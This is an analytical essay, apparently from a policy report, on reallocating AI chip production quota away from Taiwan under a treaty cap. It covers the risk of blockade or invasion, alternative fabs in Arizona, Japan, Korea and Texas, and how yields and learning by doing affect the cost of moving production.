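We can estimate f by multiplying each event's yearly probability by the years of output that would be lost if it happened, then adding the results. The numbers below are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Event | Chance per year | Years of output lost | Contribution to f |
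|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 4% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Blockade | 2% | 0.75 | 1.5% |
| Invasion | 1% | 4 | 4.0% |
| Earthquake | 2% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 6.0% |

Invasion is the least likely event in this example but contributes two-thirds of the total, because the fabs would take so long to replace. If recovery took two years instead of four, f would fall to 4%. Better estimates of how quickly companies could rebuild fabs would therefore be about as useful as better estimates of the chance of war.

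The value of k is even less certain, and it falls as production moves, so the first units moved are worth the most. Suppose buyers together spend the same amount on AI chips whatever the price. If only 10% of production survived an attack, chips would sell for ten times the normal price. If 40% survived, they would sell for two and a half times the normal price, and the highest acceptable loss would drop from 39% to about 14%. With f at 6% and a 20% loss of output elsewhere, moving more quota would be worthwhile only until about a quarter of production could survive.

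The test also assumes that chips made elsewhere would be available in a crisis, so chips that still need packaging in Taiwan don't count. If a war disrupted a third of production elsewhere, as the Bloomberg figures suggest, the limit of 24% would fall to about 18%. A fab also offers no protection while it is under construction, so a treaty that moved quota in 2027 might not help in a crisis in 2028.

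The test uses averages, but a government may accept a higher average cost to avoid a rare disaster, much as people buy fire insurance. That could favour moving more production. The test also treats f as fixed, although moving fabs could change the chance of an attack. It compares only two places to make a chip, while a stockpile might cover a short blockade more cheaply.

### When firms diversify too little by themselves

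Even without a treaty, companies have reasons to protect themselves. During a blockade or invasion, a chip designer with a working supplier in Arizona could sell at crisis prices while its rivals had nothing to sell. Governments need to intervene only if such rewards are smaller than the benefit to everyone else.

*Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models this question mathematically. Each firm makes its own product from one critical input, which it can buy from a cheaper but riskier foreign supplier, a safer but more expensive home supplier, or both. The firm pays a fixed cost for each supplier it uses. A single supplier can fail, or a shock can stop all the suppliers in a country.

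The economists find three ways private choices can go wrong. Buyers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. Firms ignore this extra benefit, so they diversify too little. But some of a surviving firm's profits in a crisis come at the expense of other firms still operating. This "business stealing" makes a backup supplier look more valuable to the firm than it is to society. Firms also charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them. More backup suppliers partly offset this by keeping more products on the market.

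The balance between the extra benefit to buyers and business stealing depends on how buyers respond to prices. Economists often assume that demand for each product is equally sensitive to price at every price level. Under that assumption, the two effects cancel out exactly, which leaves only the problem of high prices. If the government can subsidize purchases directly, it should do so and not intervene in supply chains. Otherwise, the best remedy is a subsidy for diversification.

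For many consumer goods, however, buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises. Business stealing then outweighs the extra benefit to buyers, and firms may diversify too much. A government that had already corrected high prices should tax diversification in this case. In one version of the model, the right tax equals the whole cost of the second supplier. Without that correction, whether to tax or subsidize diversification depends on how strongly total demand reacts to price. In simulations with two equally risky countries, Grossman and colleagues find that a tax is best if a 1% price increase reduces demand by 1.2%, and a subsidy is best if it reduces demand by 1.7%.

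In the model, the government may even want to encourage sourcing from abroad when foreign suppliers are riskier. As foreign suppliers become less reliable, more firms rely on home suppliers alone, so few products remain if production in the home country fails. For AI chips, this is a reason to leave some production in Taiwan and not to concentrate the moved quota in a single safer place such as Arizona.

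Under a production cap, high prices are no longer a reason to promote diversification in normal times, because the treaty restricts output deliberately. The case for a backup must rest on what it adds in a crisis, when output would fall below the cap. The model also assumes that firms can choose their suppliers. If the treaty froze each place's share of production, TSMC could not make more AI chips in Arizona, however strong its incentives.

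If companies held the quotas, their incentives would matter again, and those incentives could be too weak for a reason the model leaves out. In a war, governments might control prices or ration AI chips. A firm would then have paid for a backup supplier in peacetime without earning crisis prices later. Suppose f is 6% and chips are worth five times as much to society in a crisis, but the firm can charge only the normal price. The firm will move production only if it loses less than 6% of output, although society would benefit from a move that lost up to 24%. A promise to let firms charge more in a crisis could close part of this gap, but companies might not believe it.

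### What a treaty would be protecting

The value of k also depends on why the parties want chips. Parties to an agreement that deliberately limits AI chips cannot count every missing chip as a loss, the way a study of the uncapped market would.

One aim could be to keep existing AI services running. Chips already installed outside Taiwan would keep working during a blockade, so new chips would be needed only to replace those that wear out. In the earlier illustration, 20 million chips are in use, 4 million wear out each year, and annual production is capped at 5 million. If an attack stopped 94% of production, about 16 million chips would still be running after one year, but only 9 million after three. If 40% of production continued safely elsewhere, 18 million would be running after one year and 14 million after three. A short blockade would therefore do limited harm to services, and owners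 could reduce the harm further by running old chips for longer. Most of the benefit of moving quota would come in an outage lasting several years.

The parties might care more about the balance between them. Huawei's chips do not depend on fabs in Taiwan, so an attack could leave China with most of the world's remaining AI chip production. The agreement, which depends on both China and the United States, might collapse at the same time. Quota in Arizona or an allied country would then be worth much more to the United States than the services it supported. Moving quota to China would also reduce dependence on Taiwan, but it would not improve the United States' position relative to China. China would value quota moved to its own fabs, but not quota moved to the United States or its allies.

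Protecting production for the sake of this balance conflicts with the purpose of the cap, because a fab that could supply the United States after an attack could also supply a breakout. People who support a cap because they fear advanced AI might not mind if production stopped everywhere for a year. For them k could be zero, and any move that lost output would then fail the break-even test. They would see it differently if the attack stopped only one side's production and started a race.

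AI quota is a weak tool for protecting the supply of other chips made in the same fabs, although these chips account for much of the damage in the economic estimates. Apple, for example, could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales in a war, according to Bloomberg Economics. AI chips take up only about 12% of the wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes, so moving 30% of AI chip production would shift less than 4% of those wafers. The effect would be larger if orders for AI chips persuaded a company to build a whole fab that could switch to phone or computer chips in an emergency. Packaging lines would offer little of this protection because they have few other uses. Governments that mainly want a safer supply of ordinary chips could subsidize fabs for them directly.

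## Choosing which locations could receive quota

Moving quota out of Taiwan protects supply only if the new location can make finished AI chips while Taiwan is producing nothing. Few locations are close to being able to do this. TSMC's Arizona fab makes suitable dies but sends them to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung and Intel have their own advanced processes and packaging plants, but most AI chip designers have designed their products for TSMC's. TSMC's German fab would be far from any war over Taiwan, but it will use processes too old for AI chips.

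### What a recipient needs

A recipient needs a suitable process in volume production. For current AI chips this means roughly 5 nanometres or below, including N4, a 4-nanometre version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Construction plans are a poor guide to when production will start. In *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona* (2022), TSMC scheduled 3-nanometre production in Arizona for 2026. It later delayed the start to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026).

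The fab should also have a known yield on large dies, because success with phone chips is weak evidence that it can make AI chips well. An AI processor die can cover about 8 square centimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print at once, while a phone processor covers about 1. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. With an average of one random defect per 10 square centimetres, about 90% of the phone dies would work but only 45% of the AI dies would.

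Packaging and memory have to be available without passing through Taiwan. Memory is easier, because SK Hynix and Samsung make their high-bandwidth memory mainly in South Korea. Micron is more exposed, since it has large memory fabs in Taiwan.

Fabs use a great deal of power and water and need thousands of trained staff. *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC considers all of these when it chooses a site in the United States, along with room to expand and the expected return on its investment. Treaty negotiators would also have to consider exposure to the military threat and whether AI chip designers were willing to use the fab, since a foundry with no AI chips to make cannot use quota.

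A location must meet all these conditions at once, so the slowest one sets the date:

earliest supply = the latest of the dates for dies, packaging, memory and a tested design

Arizona has made suitable dies since late 2024, but if packaging there starts only in 2029, its first chips that don't depend on Taiwan will also come that year.

The table compares the main candidates. Dates for fabs that had not opened are company targets, and the targets for Samsung, Rapidus and TSMC's German fab are from 2025 or earlier.

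| Site | Process | Wafers a month | Volume production | Main customers | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | About 10,000 in early 2025, 30,000 planned | Since late 2024 | Apple, AMD, Nvidia | Taiwan, until an Arizona plant opens |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Not published | Third quarter of 2027 | American chip designers | As above |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Not published | By the end of the decade | AMD and others | As above |
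| TSMC Japan, first fab | 12–28 nm | About 55,000 planned | Since late 2024 | Sony, Denso | Not relevant to AI chips |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Not published | 2028 | Not announced | None announced in Japan |
| TSMC Germany | 12–28 nm | 40,000 planned | End of 2027 | Bosch, Infineon, NXP | Not relevant to AI chips |
| Samsung South Korea | 2–5 nm | Not published | 2 nm since late 2025 | Samsung's own phone business and others | South Korea |
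| Samsung Texas | 2 nm | Not published | 2026 | Tesla | South Korea |
| Intel Arizona | 18A (2-nm class) | Perhaps 40,000 at most | Since late 2025 | Mostly Intel itself | New Mexico |
| Rapidus Japan | 2 nm | Small at first | 2027 | A few early partners | Pilot line in Hokkaido |

### TSMC in Arizona and perhaps Texas

TSMC's first Arizona fab achieves yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. However, most of its known output is small dies. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026 for products such as phones, tablets and watches. AMD has received millions of processors (Deutscher, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, 2026). The best evidence that the fab can make AI processors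 is Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use very large dies. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* says their production has begun, but TSMC hasn't published their yield.

The fab started at about 10,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a plan to reach 30,000, according to Wikipedia's *TSMC Arizona*. Apple's order suggests that output has already grown. If one wafer yields 500 to 600 working phone chips, making 100 million chips a year takes about 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, or somewhat fewer if many are small watch chips.

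Even 10,000 wafers a month could supply a large share of the chips allowed under a tight production cap. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies, and a Blackwell chip uses two. If 60% of the dies worked, an invented figure, each wafer would provide 18 chips, and 10,000 wafers a month would provide about 2.2 million chips a year. At 30,000 wafers a month the total would be 6.5 million, more than the entire global quota under the illustrative cap of 5 million. TSMC could therefore use a large AI quota in Arizona without all the fabs it plans there, but it would need packaging and would have to take wafers from Apple or add capacity for AI chips.

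The later fabs matter more for keeping up with new designs. TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025 and now expects to start volume production on its 3-nanometre process in the third quarter of 2027, according to the October earnings call transcribed by 张. In the two years between, TSMC has to install equipment and get the line working reliably, and customers have to test their designs on it. TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025 and expects production on its 2-nanometre process and its successor, A16, by the end of the decade. Chen reports that site preparation for the fourth fab had begun by July 2026.

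TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. It plans to make 4-, 3- and 2-nanometre chips across the campus, and eventually chips on the still newer A14 process, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). The company gave no production date for the fifth fab. TSMC had begun building the second fab by December 2022, so it will have taken nearly five years to reach volume production. At the same pace, the fifth would reach volume production in late 2031.

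At the ceremony, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump added this to the existing $265 billion to get $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that its "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion" (Coglianese, 2026, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*). Wei had meant the $100 billion that TSMC announced in July.

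The earlier announcements support TSMC's figure. The Department of Commerce listed an original commitment of $65 billion, another $100 billion in March 2025 and a further $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. The White House nevertheless repeated the higher number in a statement the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). Planners should use $265 billion and the 12 fabs and packaging plants that go with it, since the ceremony added no capacity to the plan.

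A site in Texas is possible but uncertain. In November TSMC applied for a tax reduction on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, which would make 2-nanometre or more advanced chips. Construction would begin in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031 (黃). TSMC would buy most of the fab's equipment in 2030 (Downing, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026). The state estimates that the reduction would save TSMC $354 million, and the company says it is still evaluating the investment (GeekRadar, *Why a Texas school district has a say*, 2026).

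The Texas comptroller supports the application, but the governor and the local school district must also agree. The district has scheduled a hearing for 10 December. TSMC is considering more land in Arizona as an alternative. Wei has also discussed using Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build, on condition that TSMC runs any fab involved. None of these projects is firm enough to count towards an allocation before the 2030s.

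Packaging will determine how soon Arizona can substitute for Taiwan. In January, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) said two packaging plants would reportedly start by 2028, but TSMC has since set a target of 2029 for its first. Amkor, an American packaging company with an agreement to work with TSMC, is building a plant in nearby Peoria and plans to start production in early 2028. TSMC hasn't specified which chips its own plant will package, and a line for phone or server processors might not suit AI chips.

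Shortages of staff or water could also slow the expansion. TSMC Arizona employs more than 3,500 people and expects the full campus to employ over 18,000. Phoenix is in a desert, and TSMC plans to complete a water recycling plant in 2028 that would let it recycle at least 90% of its water. More quota would not help if TSMC lacked the engineers, electricity or water to use it.

### TSMC in Japan and Germany

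TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, has been in volume production since late 2024. It makes processing chips for image sensors, car chips and similar products on processes between 12 and 28 nanometres. Quota for this fab would either go unused or go to AI chips as dated as Nvidia's V100. Each of these would count as much towards a cap on chip numbers as a far more capable chip from Arizona.

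The second Kumamoto fab is a much stronger candidate. TSMC originally planned it for older processes but now intends to make 3-nanometre chips there from 2028. In December 2025, EMSNow reported possible delays. By October 2026, Wei described the plan as going smoothly. His prepared remarks mentioned no packaging plant in Japan, but the fab could supply dies to Amkor or TSMC in Arizona once their packaging lines were ready. The dies would have to cross the Pacific during a war, but they are light enough to go by air.

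TSMC's fab in Dresden, Germany, is a joint venture with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. It will make chips for cars and industrial machines on the same range of older processes as the first Kumamoto fab, with production due by the end of 2027. Europe would be an attractive place for quota because it is far from Taiwan and close to ASML's factories, but someone would first have to build a fab there that can make AI chips, which would probably take at least five years.

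### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung in South Korea could probably supply AI chips without Taiwan sooner than anyone else outside China. It has processes from 5 down to 2 nanometres, makes high-bandwidth memory, and can package the two together. It also develops its own processes, so a blockade of Taiwan wouldn't cut its fabs off from their research centre.

Samsung's main difficulty has been winning and keeping customers. It started making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, before TSMC, but attracted few outside orders. SemiWiki, an industry website, even says TSMC's 3-nanometre process has no competition among foundries. Designers have often complained about Samsung's yields, which the company doesn't publish. A negotiator would need to see results for large AI dies before treating Samsung's capacity as equivalent to TSMC's.

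Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is further from the military threat and is due to make Tesla's AI6 processor, part of a July 2025 agreement for Tesla to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung through 2033. Samsung had earlier proposed an advanced packaging plant at Taylor, but the project that the US government funded in December 2024 did not include one. Unless Samsung adds packaging in the United States or hires another company to do it, AI chips that need high-bandwidth memory would have to go to South Korea for the final steps, which would avoid Taiwan but leave production exposed to a wider war.

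Intel has the most complete set of plants in the United States. Its Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, began volume production on the 18A process in late 2025, its plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, packages advanced chips, and it develops its processes in Oregon. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts the 18A line's maximum output at about 40,000 wafers a month, compared with roughly 90,000 for TSMC's 2-nanometre process by the end of 2026, but gives no source for the Intel figure. If that figure is even roughly right, the line is large enough for a substantial AI quota.

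Intel has so far used 18A mainly for its own laptop and server processors, which have small dies. Microsoft and Amazon announced plans in 2024 to use the process, but their plans don't show that Intel can make large AI dies at a good yield. Designers could avoid part of the problem if they designed an AI processor from the start as several smaller dies connected with Intel's packaging. Intel would also need memory from South Korea until SK Hynix or Micron built enough capacity in the United States. SK Hynix plans to open a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028, but most of the memory dies would still come from Korea.

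Rapidus is a much less certain option. The Japanese government set it up with large domestic firms in 2022, and it is building a fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. It made its first working prototype transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. It has never made chips commercially, and there is no public data on its yield for any product, let alone a large AI die. Rapidus would probably make few chips with quota for 2027, but an allocation could reserve a small amount for it from a later date.

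For the next two years, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States offer the most protection for any chip that a designer has already adapted to their manufacturing processes. But nearly all existing Nvidia, Google and AMD designs depend on TSMC. For these, TSMC's Arizona site is the best candidate from about 2028 or 2029, followed by its Kumamoto site.

### Risks that overseas sites share with Taiwan

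A blockade of Taiwan alone might leave factories in South Korea and Japan working almost normally, but a war between China and the United States might disrupt them. Samsung's largest fab complex is in Pyeongtaek, the same city as Camp Humphreys, the biggest American base overseas. North Korea could also take the opportunity to threaten the South. Kumamoto is on Kyushu, the closest of Japan's main islands to Taiwan, and American forces would probably fight from bases on Kyushu and Okinawa. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for using force to defend an ally.

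Rapidus's fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, is farther away, over 2,000 kilometres from Taiwan, but Chitose also has a military air base. China might avoid attacking any of these countries to keep them out of the war. Even then, shipping and insurance problems could interrupt deliveries of fuel, chemicals and memory.

The break-even test can include this shared risk. Let s be the fraction of a site's normal output that continues when Taiwan's stops. Moving a unit of quota then pays if

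d < fsk / (1 − f + fsk)

where f is the fraction of time that Taiwan's output is unavailable, k is the relative value of a chip in a crisis and d is the fraction of output lost by producing elsewhere. With the earlier illustrative values of 6% for f and 5 for k, a site that kept 90% of its output in a crisis would justify a loss of up to 22%. A site that kept 50% would justify only 14%, and one that kept 20% would justify 6%. These values of s are invented, but Arizona's is almost certainly higher than South Korea's or Japan's in a war. In a blockade without fighting, all three might be close to 100%.

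Distance from Taiwan isn't enough if a fab depends on its parent company there. TSMC develops new processes in Hsinchu and first mass-produces chips with them in Taiwan. Its 2-nanometre process went into production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025, several years before it is due in Arizona. Taiwan's government also limits how soon TSMC can take its newest processes abroad. An overseas fab could keep making existing chips without the research centre in Hsinchu, but it might struggle to solve a difficult yield problem or introduce the next process.

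The fabs also rely on people from Taiwan, who made up about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 workers in Arizona in 2024. These workers would still be in Arizona when a blockade began, so production wouldn't stop at once. But TSMC could not easily send more specialists to start a new line, and some workers might want to return to their families. Training local staff before a crisis would reduce these risks, and TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona that could help.

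Supplies are harder to assess because TSMC doesn't publish a full list of what each fab buys from Taiwan. A fab may, for example, depend on Taiwan for photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's circuit pattern. It can keep using the masks it has, but it needs new ones for new designs or to replace damaged ones. According to Downing, TSMC's Texas application includes a mask shop inside the fab, which would remove that possible dependence. Fabs may also depend on Taiwan for spare parts and chemicals. A January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan provided for $250 billion to bring more of the semiconductor supply chain to the United States, which suggests that much of it was still elsewhere.

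Negotiators could ask a candidate fab to show that it can operate for a year without people, parts or materials from Taiwan. A trial of several months using only local staff and non-Taiwanese suppliers would be better evidence than a written inventory. A site that failed could still receive some quota, with a lower value of s in the calculation. Samsung and Intel would have an advantage in this test because their engineers and research are outside Taiwan.

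Moving all production to Arizona would recreate the risk of geographic concentration on a smaller scale. TSMC's campus, Intel's Fab 52 and Amkor's new plant are all in the Phoenix area, so a long drought or a failure of the regional power grid could affect all three. A fab in Texas or Kumamoto would add more protection against these events than another one in Phoenix. Giving quota to Intel or Samsung would also protect against a problem specific to TSMC, such as a cyberattack that spread through its fabs.

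### Moving a design to another foundry

AI chip designers can move a product from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to its fabs in Arizona fairly easily if both run the same process. The circuits stay the same, but the designer still has to test chips from the new line. AMD has done this with its fifth-generation EPYC server processors, according to GeekRadar. The company also plans to make the next generation on TSMC's 2-nanometre process in Arizona.

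Customers seem willing to shift production away from Taiwan. TrendForce cites reports that they have already reserved capacity at three upcoming Arizona fabs, and perhaps at a fourth, partly because of geopolitical risk. These commitments are better evidence of demand than a government announcement, though TrendForce is relying on press reports rather than published contracts.

Moving a chip design to Samsung or Intel is much harder because their processes differ from TSMC's, even when the names are similar. Each foundry has its own transistors, wiring layers and rules for how close together features may be. A chip's layout follows those rules, so the designer cannot send the same files to another foundry.

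The chip's functions can stay mostly the same, but engineers have to rebuild them from the new foundry's standard circuit blocks. They also need new versions of the memory blocks inside the die and of the circuits that connect it to high-bandwidth memory and other chips, which are especially difficult because they must work at very high speed. The engineers then check that signals arrive on time, power use is acceptable and the chip doesn't overheat. If the design misses its targets, they may have to change the architecture as well.

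The foundry next makes new masks and a first batch of wafers, which takes several months. Engineers test the chips and often find faults that require another batch. Packaging adds more work because TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB-T connect dies in different ways. Before the foundry can increase production, the designer must also qualify the finished chip by running it under heat and stress to check that it will last. The whole process commonly takes two to three years for a complex chip and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

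Wei's estimate of about five years covers the longer path from choosing a new process to volume production. He has a commercial interest in making it sound difficult to change foundries, but even the lower estimate is too long for a company to wait until a blockade begins before redesigning its chip. Undamaged fabs in Taiwan might be working again before the new chip was ready. The redesign would help mainly if an invasion stopped Taiwan's production for years.

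Companies have shortened the delay by designing for two foundries at once. Apple did this in 2015 with the A9 phone processor, which Samsung made on a 14-nanometre process and TSMC on a 16-nanometre one. The two versions performed similarly but had different layouts and sizes. Apple returned to TSMC alone for the next generation, which suggests a second supplier wasn't worth the trouble in normal times. In October 2025 Musk said Samsung and TSMC would both make Tesla's AI5 chip, so the approach is also possible for AI processors.

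Quota could give designers a stronger reason to use a second foundry. If Nvidia could obtain more chips under the cap by using Intel or Samsung as well as TSMC, a second design might be worth the cost. Designers would have to start work well before the quota took effect. To have a second version of a major AI chip in volume production by 2030, a designer would probably need to choose the second foundry by 2027.

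## Counting the output and money lost in less experienced fabs

A fab new to a process usually makes more faulty chips than an established one, and its wafers cost more. Moving AI chip quota to newer fabs could therefore reduce the world's supply of AI chips, raise their cost, or both. The number of chips lost would depend mostly on the new fab's defects and on whether the treaty caps wafers or finished chips. The extra cost of making wafers outside Taiwan is better documented and is probably small compared with the price of an AI chip.

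### Why inexperience matters most for large dies

Stray particles and flaws in the circuit pattern ruin some of the dies on every wafer. Engineers measure how common these faults are by the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. In the simplest model, defects land at random, like raindrops on paving stones, and a die works only if none lands on it. The yield is then

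yield = e^(−area × defect density)

where e is about 2.718. For a large AI die of 8 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives the 45% yield in the earlier example, and 0.2 gives only 20%. The table compares dies of different sizes.

| Defects per cm² | Phone die (1 cm²) | Medium die (4 cm²) | Large AI die (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 67% | 45% |
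| 0.15 | 86% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 45% | 20% |

If defect density doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a company making phone chips loses about a tenth of its output, while a company making large AI dies loses more than half.

Suppose the world produces 100 AI wafers, each with room for 60 large dies, and an established fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre processes all of them. About 2,700 of the 6,000 dies work. Negotiators then move 30 of the wafers to a newer fab with 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The 70 wafers that stay provide 1,890 working dies and the 30 that move provide 360, for a total of 2,250, or about 17% fewer.

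The simple model probably exaggerates the loss, because real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on one die do no more harm than one, so the same number of defects ruins fewer dies. Engineers often allow for this with a different formula:

yield = (1 + area × defect density / c)^(−c)

A lower value of c means more clustering. If c is 2, the established fab's yield is 51% and the newer fab's is 31%, and moving 30 wafers loses about 12% of the working dies.

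Designers can reduce the loss much further by selling defective dies. An AI processor consists largely of many copies of the same small computing unit, and the manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 of these units, but the main version of the chip uses only 132, so a die with a few faulty units can still be sold as a normal H100. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of defects hit units that the manufacturer can switch off. The yields would then be about 85% in the established fab and 73% in the newer one, and moving 30 wafers would lose only about 4% of the output. Dies with too many faulty units for the main version can be sold as a weaker, cheaper model.

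Dividing a processor into smaller dies also helps. In the table, a 4-square-centimetre die made with 0.2 defects per square centimetre has the same yield as an 8-square-centimetre die made with 0.1. Halving the die area would therefore offset a doubling of the defect density, but it would complicate the packaging.

Chips can also fail during packaging, which can waste a working processor and its memory. The yield of TSMC's CoWoS packaging process is above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). If a new packaging line achieved only 90%, it would make about 8% fewer chips from the same parts. These failures would be expensive because memory is the costliest part of an AI chip.

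### Capping wafers, chips or computing power

The 17% loss in the example assumes that the treaty limits the number of wafers. The newer fab then cannot start more wafers to make up for its poor yield, so the world gets fewer chips.

If the treaty capped working chips instead, the newer fab could process as many wafers as it needed to fill its quota. Thirty per cent of the original output is 810 working dies. At 12 per wafer, the newer fab would need 67.5 wafers, while the established fab would need 30. Total output would stay at 2,700 dies but would take 137.5 wafers instead of 100. The extra wafers would cost money and might take capacity away from phone or computer chips.

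Lower yields at a less experienced fab add modestly to the cost of each AI chip. Suppose a wafer costs $18,000 and provides enough dies for 18 finished chips, or $1,000 per chip. If the yield halved, the wafer cost would rise to $2,000 per chip. The additional $1,000 is about 3% of the price of a chip that sells for $30,000. These prices are illustrative, but wafers are a small part of what buyers pay for an AI chip today.

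If a quota caps the number of chips, a partly defective chip with 80% of the normal computing power would use a whole unit of quota, so a company short of quota might throw it away and wait for a better one. If the quota caps computing power instead, the chip would use only 0.8 units, and the company could sell it without wasting quota. Each unit of its computing power would still cost more, because the chip would need about as much packaging and perhaps as much memory as a full-strength one.

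| Unit of the cap | Effect of a poor yield | Partly defective dies | Effect when the yield improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Fewer chips | Worth selling | More chips |
| Working chips | Higher cost | Weaker ones may go to waste | Lower cost |
| Computing power | Higher cost | Worth selling | Lower cost |

A wafer cap also allows more output as fabs improve. If the newer fab in the example caught up with the established one, the world's output would rise 20%, from 2,250 dies to 2,700, under the same cap. People who support a cap to slow AI development might consider this a loophole. Negotiators could lower the cap as yields rose, but fabs would then have less reason to improve.

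The unit used to set the cap can decide whether moving quota passes the break-even test. With the earlier illustrative values, the highest acceptable loss was 24% of the output moved. Under a wafer cap, a fab with twice the defect density would lose 55% of that output and fail the test. If the manufacturer could switch off most of the faulty units on its chips, the loss would fall to about 15% and the fab would pass. Under a cap on chips or computing power, output would stay the same, and moving quota would make sense if the protection was worth the extra money. Negotiators who want to diversify production should therefore prefer a cap on chips or computing power to a cap on wafers, provided inspectors can count the chips or computing power reliably.

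### How quickly new fabs improve

Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the improvement that comes with experience. The best-known study of it in the chip industry is Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), which examined seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. It found that costs fell by an average of about 20% each time a company's cumulative experience doubled.

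Companies also learned from each other. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip as it did when another company made one. This spillover was as strong between countries as within them. As a formula,

experience = own past output + ⅓ × other companies' past output

Suppose a new producer has made 1 million AI chips and an established one has made 15 million. Without spillover, the new producer's costs would be about 2.4 times the established producer's. With the spillover, the new producer has experience equivalent to making 6 million chips, and its costs would be only about 35% higher than the established producer's.

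More recent work also suggests that inexperience is less of a handicap than assumed. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász, Lane and colleagues applied a similar approach to modern chipmaking. Their preliminary estimates show a smaller learning effect than is commonly believed, and large spillovers between countries. They think chip designers may carry knowledge from one foundry to another, and that companies also transfer technology through licences and foreign investment.

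Goldberg and colleagues warn that these spillovers depend on companies, which may choose to withhold their knowledge. TSMC has a strong incentive to teach its own engineers in Arizona but none to teach Intel or Rapidus. The estimates are therefore more encouraging for TSMC's overseas fabs than for its competitors. Neither study measured yields on large AI dies, and the memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied are much simpler than AI processors.

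Irwin and Klenow also found that experience making one generation of memory chips helped with the next in only two of the seven cases. If the same holds for processors, a quota for 4-nanometre chips might do little to prepare a fab for 2-nanometre production. A recipient would need to keep gaining experience on newer processes.

*TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (Fortune, October 2024) reported that yields at the Arizona fab were higher than Taiwan's only six months after the fab had begun making test wafers. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts the lead at about four percentage points but gives two reasons not to read much into it. TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for over two years, and Arizona was mostly making dies of about 1 square centimetre, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia's much larger ones.

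In January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei described Arizona's yield and defect density as "almost equal to Taiwan" (TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Borecraft's blog post *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) puts the 4-nanometre yield at about 92%, slightly above Taiwan's, but gives no source. If that figure is for 1-square-centimetre dies, the simple model implies a yield of about 51% for large AI dies before the manufacturer switches off any faulty units.

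Arizona's results show that TSMC can copy a mature process abroad with little loss of output. Its 3-nanometre process will also be mature when it reaches Arizona in 2027, nearly five years after production began in Taiwan. TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan because its factories and researchers need to work closely together, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A treaty that required the newest process to start abroad would probably reduce output much more than one that accepted a delay of a few years.

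Samsung, Intel and Rapidus cannot copy a mature process from TSMC, and the evidence about their yields is weaker. In September 2024, Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said its 18A process had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. At 0.4, the simple model gives a yield of 67% for a die of 1 square centimetre but only 4% for a large AI die. Volume production was still a year away, so the defect density has probably fallen a lot since. In October 2025, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said yields were high enough to supply products but not yet high enough to earn the profit margins Intel wanted.

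Korean news reports in late 2025 put the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre phone processor at roughly 50–60%. If a 1-square-centimetre die had a 60% yield and random defects caused all the failures, fewer than 2% of large AI dies would work. The real share would almost certainly be higher, because some phone dies fail for being too slow or using too much power, and AI chip designers can switch off faulty units. Even so, a yield that is acceptable for phones may be far too low for AI chips. Assuming that Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would have twice TSMC's defect density may be optimistic for the first years of a new process.

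### How small a quota can be

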